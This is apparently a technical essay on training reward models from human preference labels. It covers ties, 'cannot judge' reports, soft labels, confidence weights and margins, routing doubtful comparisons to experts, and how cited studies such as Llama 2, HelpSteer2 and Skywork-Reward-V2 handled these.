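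This result is a reason not to expect ties to help everywhere, but it is weak evidence about language models. The judge was a program, the games were small, and the test did not measure reliance on irrelevant features. Some of the ties may also have provided no training signal. When two predictions are identical, the program labels them a tie, but the model always gives them the same probability, so the loss produces no gradient.

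### When an annotator reports the tie

In these experiments, only the Chatbot Arena ties came from people's votes. Chen and colleagues took theirs from an automatic translation metric and from the score gaps of a DPO model. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings for UltraFeedback, and Liu and colleagues generated theirs from a reward model's scores. The tied hotels were designed to be equal.

In Rao and Kupper's account, an annotator's tie means that the difference between two answers was too small for that annotator to perceive, and annotators vary in what they can perceive. Someone without medical training may honestly call two dosage instructions equal because both are clear and polite, although one would harm the patient. Their tie shows only that the answers are similar in the ways they can assess.

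Wrongly labeling a pair as a tie matters because training on ties lowers the reward model's weight on whatever differs between the two responses. If the responses are equally good, only irrelevant features differ. If one gives the wrong dosage, correctness differs too, and training lowers the weight on it as well.

Selecting the ties with the largest score gaps could make this worse. A large gap between responses known to be equal shows that the model's scores depend on something irrelevant, but if the tie is an annotator's judgment, the gap may instead reflect an error that the annotator missed and the model penalized. The selection rule would put both kinds of tie near the top of the list because it uses only the size of the gap.

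### Doubt is not equality

The problem is more serious with cannot-judge reports, because the annotator has not found the responses equal and may even suspect an important difference.

Suppose 100 annotators each compare a valid mathematical proof with a broken one. Sixty cannot judge, 36 choose the valid proof, and 4 choose the broken one. If the developer drops the 60 "cannot judge" responses, the average label is 0.9 and the reward model learns a score gap of 2.2. If the developer sets them to 0.5, the average label falls to 0.66 and the gap also falls to 0.66. The odds in favour of the valid proof drop from 9:1 to about 2:1, although none of the 60 annotators reported that the proofs were equally good.

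The valid proof still scores higher in this example because some annotators could recognise it. If none could, every label would be 0.5. The reward model might have learned from other comparisons to tell valid proofs from broken ones, and training on these labels would weaken that ability. Dropping the reports would leave it unchanged.

A target of 0.5 can still be defended because it accurately describes the annotator's belief that the two proofs are equally likely to be the better one. It would also reduce a reward model's confidence when that confidence had a bad basis, such as one proof being longer. But the two proofs differ in both length and validity, so the target cannot reduce the weight on length without also reducing the weight on validity.

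Her belief is also the wrong thing to train on. The reward model is supposed to estimate which response is better, but her 50% describes what she knows about mathematics. If the developer hired annotators who knew less mathematics, more labels would move to 0.5 and the learned gap would shrink, even though the proofs were the same.

To get the benefits of ties, a developer needs a labeling form that records "equally good" separately from "cannot judge". Llama 2 used a single label for both.

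## Can an annotator's stated confidence set a soft label or a weight?

An unsure annotator often still leans one way. If she is 60% sure that response A is better, a target of 0.5 discards her leaning, and a hard label discards her doubt. A developer can keep both by using her confidence as a soft label of 0.6, or can give her choice a hard label with a lower weight. Early in training, the two methods can push the two responses' scores apart equally hard, but they eventually lead to different score gaps.

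### What each one does to the score gap

A soft label changes the score gap at which the loss is lowest, while a weight w only multiplies the slope of the loss, giving w × (s(d) − q). The table compares how strongly the loss moves the scores for a pair labelled A.

| Gap d | Hard label, weight 1 | Hard label, weight 0.4 | Soft label of 0.7, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 apart | 0.20 apart | 0.20 apart |
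| 0.85 | 0.30 apart | 0.12 apart | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 apart | 0.05 apart | 0.18 together |
| 4 | 0.02 apart | 0.01 apart | 0.28 together |

When the score gap d is 0, a weight of 0.4 and a soft label of 0.7 have the same effect. Once the gap exceeds 0.85, the soft label reduces it, while the weighted label keeps increasing it.

Weights do affect the final gap when labels conflict. If one annotator chooses A with weight 1 and another chooses B with weight 0.4, the combined loss is lowest when the odds of A are 1 to 0.4, a gap of 0.92. With equal weights, the gap would be zero.

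### Turning a paid report into a target

Under a payment threshold of 0.75, an annotator should mark "unsure" when her confidence is below 0.75. If the form also lets her record a leaning, "unsure, leaning A" means that her confidence in A is between 0.5 and 0.75. A soft label at the midpoint, 0.625, corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.625 / 0.375), or about 0.51.

The midpoint is the right target only if the beliefs behind these labels average 0.625, as they would if they were spread evenly over the range. If most unsure annotators barely lean either way and their average belief is 0.55, the right gap is 0.20. The midpoint also assumes that annotators respond to the payment as intended. The cautious annotator described earlier, who skips whenever her confidence is below 87%, uses the same label for a wider range of beliefs, whose midpoint of 0.68 corresponds to a gap of 0.77.

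Clear choices need soft labels too, because a label of 1 treats an annotator who is 76% sure as certain. An annotator who makes a clear choice under this rule is between 75% and 100% sure, so the midpoint is 0.875 and the gap is 1.95.

The payment rule also gives an annotator no reason to report her leaning carefully, because an unsure label leaves her bonus unchanged whichever way she leans. Shah and Zhou's version with a "moderately sure" level avoids this by paying more when the answer is right. Workers choose that level when they are between about 56% and 83% sure, so the midpoint of the range is 0.69 and the corresponding gap is 0.82.

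An annotator's stated confidence of 70% can be the wrong target even if it is honest and accurate. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair, and each is 70% sure of her choice. If they make mistakes independently, about 70 choose the better response and 30 choose the other. Hard labels then average 0.7, which gives a reward gap of 0.85. Soft labels average 0.58, because 70 of them are 0.7 and 30 are 0.3, which gives a gap of 0.32. The split between the annotators already reflects their doubt, so using soft labels counts it twice.

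The result is different if all 100 annotators rely on the same weak clue and lean the same way. Hard labels then average 1 and push the scores apart without limit, while soft labels average 0.7. Individual soft labels therefore help most when annotators have the same doubt. This also applies when each pair has only one annotator but the reward model sees many similar pairs.

### Experiments with people's stated confidence

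In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give an example of how single labels can hide doubt that all annotators share. If every annotator thinks a picture is 51% likely to show one thing and 49% likely to show another, a dataset that records only their top choices will show unanimous agreement.

The researchers asked 248 people to label 1,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Most of the pictures were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. Each person named the most likely category and its probability, could add a second category with its own probability, and marked any categories that the picture definitely did not show. About six people labelled each picture. For comparison, the researchers used existing labels that averaged the single choices of about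 51 people per picture.

Image classifiers trained on the two sets performed about equally well. Their average loss on held-out labels was 1.37 when trained on six people's probabilities and 1.33 when trained on 51 people's choices, compared with 2.03 for conventional hard labels. But each set of probabilities took a median of 32 seconds to collect, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single choice. Six people therefore spent about 192 seconds in total on each picture, roughly twice the 92 seconds for 51 people.

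A shorter form might remove this disadvantage. Collins and colleagues estimate that asking only for the top category and its probability would take six people 77 seconds, and labels built from those two answers worked nearly as well as labels built from the full set.

Much of the improvement may have come from using soft labels of any kind. When the researchers spread the probability evenly over the categories, the loss fell from 2.03 to 1.60, about two thirds of the improvement they got from people's real answers. The exact percentages added little. Splitting the probability equally between an annotator's two likeliest categories gave a loss of 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full labels in the same test. In a comparison of two responses, an equal split would always give a target of 0.5, so all the extra information would have to come from the percentage.

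*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested annotators' stated confidence on two text datasets. One contained 3,221 tweets, sorted by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines, and the other contained 1,480 articles debunking false claims about COVID-19, sorted into ten topics. The table shows macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that counts every category equally, and calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's predicted probability and how often it was right.

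| Labels | Vaccine tweets, F1 | Vaccine tweets, calibration error | Debunking topics, F1 | Debunking topics, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, by majority vote | 70.2 | 0.237 | 67.1 | 0.211 |
| Hard, with votes weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
| Soft, from confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| Soft, from recalibrated confidence | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

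On the vaccine tweets, most of the gain in F1 came from using confidence to decide which hard label won the vote. Switching to soft labels added 0.6 points but nearly halved the calibration error. On the debunking topics, softening every hard label by the same fixed amount also reduced the calibration error to 0.096, but gave a lower F1 of 68.8. As with the pictures, some of the benefit did not depend on the confidence annotators reported.

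The method in the last row is a Bayesian correction for annotators who mean different things by the same number. Wu and colleagues first convert the stated confidence into a probability that accounts for the number of categories, which leaves the number unchanged when there are two options. They then multiply the odds by a ratio, which is how often the annotator gives a label when her colleagues give it divided by how often she gives it when they do not. With two options and a ratio of 2, a stated 70% becomes 82%.

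This correction raised F1 on the vaccine tweets by 0.7 points over soft labels that also included annotators' second choices, but lowered it by 0.7 points on the debunking topics. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of categories and confidence levels and to the smaller overlap between annotators, which made reliability harder to estimate. The formula also raises an annotator's confidence whenever her ratio is above 1, even if her 70% judgements are already right 70% of the time and need no correction.

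The test set contained only items whose annotators were confident and, if there were several, agreed with each other. The results therefore show that training on doubtful items can help a classifier with clear cases, but they do not show how well it handles doubtful ones.

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2024) uses both soft labels and weights, in a framework called EffiARA. Six computer science students judged whether social media posts repeated known false claims about the war in Ukraine, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each post had one or two annotators. Each student also relabelled some posts after two weeks, so the researchers could measure each student's consistency as well as the agreement between students. They combined these two measures into a reliability score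 for each student and used it as a weight in the loss.

| Training labels | TwHIN-BERT, F1 | Llama 3.2, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69.9 | 73.8 |
| Soft, from confidence | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| Soft, weighted by reliability | 74.0 | 75.6 |
| Soft, with Wu and colleagues' correction | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Soft labels alone did not improve F1, but they reduced both models' calibration error. The correction performed worst. Cook and colleagues had expected this because the correction needs more overlap between annotators than their design provides.

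Reliability weighting did best, but the evidence that the weights caused the gain is weak. The combined weights ranged only from 0.96 to 1.04, so they barely changed the loss. With hard labels, the same weights lowered TwHIN-BERT's score from 69.9 to 67.7. Cook and colleagues found a significant improvement for TwHIN-BERT (p = 0.008) but not for Llama (p = 0.675). Both tests compared unweighted hard labels with weighted soft ones, so neither isolates the effect of the weights. The weights also reflect a person's general reliability, so a reliable student's guess counts as much as her most certain answer.

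The two studies convert the same rating on a five-point scale into different values. Wu and colleagues convert a 2 into 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between two options, while Cook and colleagues' formula gives 0.625 and a gap of 0.51. Wu and colleagues chose their conversion because it produced the best classifier of the conversions they tried. Neither team set the value by counting how often annotators who gave a 2 were right.

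### Soft labels in recent preference data

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained a reward model on annotators' stated confidence in comparisons of AI responses. The studies it found take their probabilities from groups of annotators or from AI systems. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from several annotations of each comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of annotators who prefer a response, and on one dataset leaves out annotations that report ties.

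According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), most datasets have too few annotators per item for the share who chose a label to be reliable. With three annotators, for example, the only possible shares are 0, a third, two thirds and 1. The paper collects its labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead. One person's stated confidence could also replace the share, if it were accurate.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) selects training pairs by a small AI model's confidence, which in effect gives each pair a weight of 0 or 1. On Anthropic's combined dataset, a larger model trained on the most confident 30% of the small model's labels scored 67.7 on a test based on a separate reward model. It scored 65.9 with all the small model's labels and 64.4 with the human labels. The result supports weighting by confidence, but the confidence comes from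 a model rather than a human annotator, and discarding 70% of the pairs also changes which topics remain.

### Strength of preference is a different report

Large preference datasets more often record how strongly an annotator prefers one response than how confident she is in that preference. If two emails are identical except that one misspells a name, she can be certain that the other is slightly better. If two answers to a physics problem contradict each other, she may be certain that one is much better but only 60% sure which, so her preference is strong but her confidence is low.

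Reported strength and reported confidence are related. The repeated judgements described earlier suggest that annotators tend to choose more consistently when the difference is large. But a loss that treats strength as confidence will give the guess about the physics problem more influence than the confident judgement about the email.

Researchers have used the strength of a preference as a margin, as a weight and as a soft label. A margin m replaces the score difference d with d − m in the ordinary loss, so training pushes hard until the preferred response is ahead by roughly m. The table shows the force from a strong preference for A under each method, with a margin of 3, a weight of 3 or a soft label of 0.95.

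| Loss | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 apart | 0.12 apart | 0.02 apart |
| Margin of 3 | 0.95 apart | 0.73 apart | 0.27 apart |
| Weight of 3 | 1.50 apart | 0.36 apart | 0.05 apart |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.45 apart | 0.07 apart | 0.03 together |

Only the soft label stops training from widening the reward gap beyond a set size, in this case 2.94. A margin changes the gap size at which the incentive to widen it weakens, but sets no upper limit.

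Meta used margins for Llama 2 and tested two sets of values. The smaller set ran from 1 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better / unsure", and the larger set ran from 3 to 0. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on held-out comparisons.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
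| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% |

The margins helped a little with strong preferences and made almost no difference to the unsure group. That group's margin was always zero, so Meta never tested whether softening its labels or reducing their weight would help.

Accuracy on the unsure group could hardly have shown an improvement. If unsure annotators pick the better response only 55% of the time, even a perfect reward model will agree with them only 55% of the time. The larger margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Meta's researchers suggested future work on calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

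*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the plain loss, a margin loss and a "scaled" loss, which weights each comparison by its preference strength (1, 2 or 3). On RewardBench, reward models trained from a general language model scored 91.5 with the plain loss, 91.5 with the margin loss and 92.7 with the scaled loss. Those trained from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. Each score comes from whichever of several saved versions did best on RewardBench, so small differences may be due to chance. DPO versions of the same losses produced language models that performed nearly the same on three tests.

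The comparison shows little about doubt, because the researchers had already removed the doubtful pairs. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They dropped pairs whose ratings spanned more than two points, and then those whose average rounded to zero, which were 22% of the samples. The averaged ratings for each remaining pair all favour the same response, so the scaled loss used preference strength to weight choices on which those annotators agreed.

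Weighting by strength can also reverse a majority. Suppose 70 annotators slightly prefer A, with a weight of 1 each, and 30 think B is much better, with a weight of 3 each. The totals are 70 for A and 90 for B, so the reward model scores B higher. A developer may want this, for instance if the 30 have noticed a dangerous error. But the score gap no longer estimates how many people prefer each response.

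Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the strength of a preference into a soft label by multiplying the difference in quality between two responses by a constant, γ, and applying the logistic function. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10, and on Reddit comments, where the difference comes from readers' votes. The table gives MT Bench scores.

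| Treatment | GPT-4 ratings | Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (DPO) | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| Close pairs dropped, best of three cut-offs | 7.07 | 7.08 |
| Every label softened equally | 7.12 | Not reported |
| Soft labels set by the quality difference | 7.53 | 7.23 |

Soft labels did better than dropping the close pairs on both datasets. They also did better than equal softening on the GPT-4 ratings, where equal softening did worse than hard labels. The size of each target therefore seems to have mattered here, whereas much of the gain in the picture experiment didn't depend on it. On the GPT-4 ratings, the model trained with these soft labels had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.20 for ordinary DPO.

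Kim and colleagues interpret a small quality difference as low annotator confidence, but they do not measure confidence. They tune γ for accuracy on held-out comparisons. For a one-point difference, the soft label is 0.62 if γ is 0.5 and 0.99 if γ is 4.4, both values that they plot. Using a single γ also means assuming that annotators find every one-point difference equally easy to see, which would not hold for the physics problem.

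A form could ask annotators for both their confidence and the strength of their preference. Confidence would then set the target and strength the weight, so a 60% guess about a large difference would have a target of 0.6 and a weight of 3. It would affect training more than a 60% guess about a small difference, but both would train the model towards the same reward gap of 0.41. None of these studies tests this combination.

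### Correcting inaccurate confidence

Suppose an annotator is right on 70% of the comparisons for which she claims 90% confidence. A soft label of 0.9 trains the model toward a reward gap of 2.20, but her accuracy justifies a gap of only 0.85. Some errors of this kind do less harm when confidence sets a weight instead. If every annotator's weight is twice what it should be, the balance between conflicting labels stays the same, and the developer can offset the larger training steps with a lower learning rate. But if only some annotators exaggerate, their labels get too much influence relative to everyone else's.

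Asking annotators for coarser confidence reports may reduce overconfidence. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites research in which people showed little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal when they had to give numerical confidence intervals. The paper adds an "unsure" option to a yes/no question instead of asking for a percentage. The developer must still decide what target to assign to "unsure".

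The most direct correction is to group an annotator's comparisons by stated confidence, count how often she was right in each group, and use that share as the soft label. This requires many comparisons with known answers. If she is right on 35 of 50 comparisons she marked "90%", the 95% confidence interval for her accuracy is about 57% to 83%, which corresponds to a reward gap between 0.3 and 1.6. Pooling annotators gives a more precise average, but it assumes that careful and overconfident annotators mean the same thing by "90%".

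Without known answers, an annotator's reliability can be estimated from how often she agrees with other annotators. Wu and colleagues' correction does this, but they warn that it fails when poor annotators agree with each other. If most annotators prefer longer responses, someone who shares that bias will look reliable, and the correction will adjust her stated confidence upward.

Ordinary gold questions are also poorly suited to checking stated confidence against accuracy, because developers choose ones with clear answers. An annotator will seldom report 60% confidence on them, and when she does, her accuracy may not match her accuracy on harder pairs. To learn how often annotators are right when they say they are 60% sure, a developer needs reliable verdicts on a sample of the comparisons they found doubtful.

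## When is it worth sending a doubtful item to an expert?

Reliable verdicts on doubtful comparisons usually have to come from someone who knows more than the first annotator and charges more. A developer should route an item to such an expert when

(expert's accuracy − current accuracy) × value of a correct label > extra cost

Current accuracy is the chance that the label is right if nobody else looks at it. The value is what the developer would pay to correct a wrong label.

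### An example with prices

Suppose a general annotator's best guess is right on 60% of the items she flags as doubtful. An expert charges $5 per item and is right on 85% of them. Sending 100 flagged items to the expert costs $500 and yields 25 more correct labels, or $20 for each extra correct label.

The developer could instead hire two more general annotators at $0.50 each and take the majority vote. If all three are equally accurate, all of them are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The extra $1 raises accuracy by 4.8 points, or about $21 per extra correct label.

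| Who decides | Extra cost per item | Accuracy | Cost per extra correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 general annotators | $1 | 64.8% | $21 |
| 5 general annotators | $2 | 68.3% | $24 |
| 7 general annotators | $3 | 71.0% | $27 |
| 11 general annotators | $5 | 75.3% | $33 |
| 27 general annotators | $13 | 85.5% | $51 |
| Expert | $5 | 85% | $20 |

The expert and the three-person vote cost nearly the same per extra correct label, but the expert adds five times as many. Each added pair of annotators improves the vote less than the pair before, and matching the expert takes 27 people. If a correct label is worth $40, sending an item to the expert nets $5, compared with $0.92 for the three-person vote. If the expert charged $6, the vote would be the better choice for labels worth between $21 and $25.

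The rule also shows how unsure an annotator should be before the developer calls an expert. Routing pays when her confidence is below

expert's accuracy − (extra cost / value of a correct label)

For a label worth $50, the cut-off is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so a developer could set the payment threshold at 0.75 and send every item that annotators skip to the expert. For a label worth $25, the cut-off is 0.65. If a label is worth less than about $14, the cut-off falls below 0.50 and sending items to the expert is never worth the money. These cut-offs assume that annotators judge their own accuracy well and that the expert is equally accurate on all the skipped items.

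### What a vote assumes

The voting figures assume that annotators make errors independently. This is a poor assumption for doubtful items, because whatever confused one annotator may confuse the others too.

Suppose general annotators are right 90% of the time on half of the flagged items. On the other half, the worse response is longer and more fluent, and they are right only 30% of the time. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of three annotators raises accuracy to 97.2% on the first half but lowers it to 21.6% on the second, so overall accuracy falls to 59.4%. Adding more annotators pushes it towards 50%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the first half and wrong on the second.

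*JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method for annotators who share a persistent bias. The method starts from an existing label and chooses the next check that minimises the expected loss. In the example, the annotators share a preference for long answers, so the best next check would come from someone without that preference. An expert may also prefer long answers, particularly if she is in a hurry.

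### Which doubts an expert can settle

The example also assumes that every item has a right answer for the expert to find. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how often this might fail in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five each. The paper counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 was contested.

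The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column is an inference from the definitions and is not part of the study.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Asking the user |
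| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% | A style rule |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A style rule |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Nothing |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% | Knowing the reader |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% | The developer's policy |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% | Knowing the model's abilities |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | The developer's policy |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | The developer's policy |
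| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% | Checking, or an expert |

Only the last category clearly calls for subject knowledge. In one contested pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. A jeweller could check both for mistakes but could not tell how much the user wanted to read. In another, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described what the server does, and the other displayed a command prompt. A database engineer might guess which the user wanted, but only the user could confirm it.

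Sending every contested HelpSteer2 pair to the $5 expert would raise average accuracy by 6 points if she improved accuracy by 25 points on only the 24% of pairs that involve errors. Each extra correct label would then cost $83, compared with $143 for MultiPref. Asking annotators why they are unsure would let the developer send only the checkable items to experts, but it would also add to the annotators' work and could discourage them from reporting doubt at all.

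These shares come from small samples, and the researchers who sorted the pairs agreed only moderately with one another. The shares also describe disagreement between people, not individual doubt. An annotator who likes short answers has no reason to report that she cannot judge. Missing knowledge therefore probably explains a larger share of the cannot-judge reports than of the contested pairs, though the study did not measure this.

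Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement between annotators. One model, trained on HelpSteer2 to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner. The average gap was 0.86 when they agreed on a tie and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, so the model scored contested pairs more like pairs with a clear winner than like ties.

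This is a problem for a developer who wants to use small score gaps to decide which pairs need another look. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the gap identified strongly contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more doubtful than a randomly chosen agreed one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Bradley–Terry reward models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not help.

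Models that predict both the average opinion and its spread did better, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Even a model scoring 0.65 would rank an agreed pair as more doubtful than a contested one about a third of the time.

### Routing on a person's report

None of the routing systems found in a search sends a comparison to an expert because a single annotator reported doubt. *Thomson* (2026) comes closest, with instructions for collecting the expert labels used to check AI judges. If two annotators, who are already specialists such as clinicians or lawyers, cannot reconcile their answers, a neutral quality-control expert decides. The instructions include no figures for cost or accuracy.

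In the largest of these projects, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public sources and selected 26 million to train reward models. If a human annotator could not tell which response was better, the team discarded the pair. It also gave priority to objective pairs with little controversy, because many of the others were too ambiguous to resolve. In some, the user had asked something vague and both responses requested clarification in different words.

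Going by the categories in *Diverging Preferences*, an expert could have done little to resolve those pairs. But Liu and colleagues also found pairs that only a specialist could judge. For these, they considered AI models with search tools the only practical alternative to expensive expert annotation.

### Routing on predicted difficulty

The same project used the reward model's mistakes to look for difficult pairs. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on pairs that people had verified. For every verified pair the model got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. If the model chose correctly and gave that choice probability p, the system retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up. For example, it retrieved four pairs for a correct choice at 60% and one pair for a correct choice at 95%.

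A group of AI models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples, so AI models rather than people judged the difficult items. In a second stage, the team processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. It kept a pair if the reward model agreed with its existing label and otherwise asked the AI models to decide, with a further check by a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

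A small amount of human labeling seems to have improved the results. Fewer than 20 annotators produced roughly 100,000 labels over about nine months, at a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a week and an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each. After eight rounds, reward models trained on the filtered and corrected data averaged 83.0 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 74.5 for a version of the process with no human guidance.

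Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI models and people, with similar verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

AI models and people together scored 6 points higher than people working without AI tools on objective pairs, but only 1 point higher on subjective ones. This is consistent with the idea that outside help can supply missing facts but cannot settle matters of taste. However, the people who made the original labels had also used AI tools, so the test favours methods like theirs.

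In a separate experiment, relabelling by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written notes on what a good response needed, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which required a search engine for factual claims and had an AI model run any code. Each condition used a different group of pairs, and training on these groups before relabelling had already produced scores that differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise. The 3.2-point gain suggests that a developer should see what a general annotator can do with a search engine before paying for an expert.

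Under the routing rule, it makes sense to try cheaper help first. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume that an AI label costs $0.05. If an AI model with search raised accuracy on flagged factual items from 60% to just 65%, each extra correct label would cost $1, compared with $20 from the expert. The expert could then label the items that remained doubtful, although she might be less accurate on them than on the full set.

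Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, route items to human or AI annotators by the expected benefit to the reward model. They trained a model on MultiPref to predict how well a reward model would perform with a given mixture of human and AI labels, then chose the mixture with the best prediction. That mixture produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns were among those that gained from a human label. This is consistent with the routing rule, since an item's difficulty matters less than how much better a person would label it than the AI model would. If a prompt is so hard that the person does no better than the AI model, a human label only adds cost.

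### Routing on an AI model's confidence

Other systems have an AI model label every item and send people the ones it is least confident about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the term "delegation" for procedures that choose who rates each example. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on fact-checking AI outputs and found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone.

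The human raters also had an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A developer who sends a doubtful comparison to an expert might therefore include the sources and withhold the first judge's answer.

*Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) proposes a different arrangement for descriptions of laboratory tests, in which human curators would receive the low-confidence labels along with the AI model's reasoning. If Jain and colleagues' result carries over, this could draw them towards the model's answer. The paper provides some evidence that the models' confidence is informative. On 1,097 records, high-confidence labels disagreed with the reference labels at most 5% of the time, while medium-confidence labels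 disagreed 33% of the time for Claude and 100% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B. But the paper does not test whether sending low-confidence labels to curators improves the final labels.

An expert's decision is also worth more if it applies to more than one item. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between AI models to choose cases for an expert to review, then uses her input to revise the labelling guide. With a few hours of expert effort, the best version of this method produced a better guide than one that experts had developed over months. If a $5 judgement becomes a rule that settles 20 similar comparisons, each comparison costs 25 cents. The same approach could deal with many disputes about format or refusals, because annotators need a rule for these more than they need facts.

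### Confident errors

Sending flagged items to an expert cannot correct mistakes that nobody flags. Suppose annotators flag 100 of 1,000 comparisons and label 60 of them correctly. They are confident about the other 900 and label 90% of those correctly, which leaves 40 flagged errors and 90 unflagged ones. The $5 expert would remove 25 errors on balance, and even an expert who never made mistakes would remove only the 40 flagged errors, leaving the other 90 in the dataset.

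If the expert also labeled the confident items and got 98% of them right, each extra correct label would cost about $62, three times as much as on the flagged items. She could instead check a random sample of the confident labels, which would at least show the developer how many errors the routing system misses and in which topics.

Using AI confidence to choose which items to review can miss even more errors. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested whether a low-cost model called Jev could keep its confident labels and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. The test used 18 tasks with 7,977 items in total. To pass, labels with at least 90% confidence had to be at least 85% accurate on the median task and cover at least 15% of its items. The paper concludes that the confident labels were not accurate enough to accept without checking,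 although confidence still helped to rank items by reliability on most tasks.

The worst result was on a task about empathy, where Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items but was right on only 38.3% of those. Nearly half of all items were therefore confident errors. Even if an expert had labelled the remaining 22% correctly, overall accuracy would have been only 52%.

To find this failure, the developer would have to compare stated confidence with accuracy separately for each task, because good results on other tasks could hide it in a combined check. Human annotators need the same check by topic, since someone may recognize when she is unsure about cooking but not about medicine.

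### When the expert is unsure too

Experts cannot judge every item either. Suppose the $5 expert cannot decide on 20% of the flagged comparisons and is right on 85% of the rest. If the developer keeps the first annotator's guesses for the undecided items, and those guesses are still right 60% of the time, overall accuracy is 80%. The cost per extra correct label rises from $20 to $25, which is more than for the three-person vote. The first annotator is probably right less than 60% of the time on items that an expert cannot judge, so it may be better to drop those items.

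In the bioassay study, an expert had marked one laboratory test "cannot define", and every AI model labelled it with low confidence. The low confidence was justified, but the proposed routing would send the item back to a curator, who might have no more information than the expert did. A second expert is worth paying for only if she has knowledge or information that the first one lacked.

The expert needs the same tie and cannot-judge options as the first annotator. Without them, an expert who is also unsure has to guess. That guess will enter the dataset as an expert's verdict, and the developer may give it more weight than the "unsure" label it replaced.

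## What happens to doubtful items in test sets and leaderboards?

Some comparisons remain doubtful even after an expert has reviewed them. Test builders can remove these items, keep them with a guessed answer, or score them by a separate rule. This choice alone can change a model's score by several points.

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch and measured how often their two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, agreed with the annotators. The table shows the results on the safety comparisons, split by how strongly annotators preferred the response they chose.

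| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
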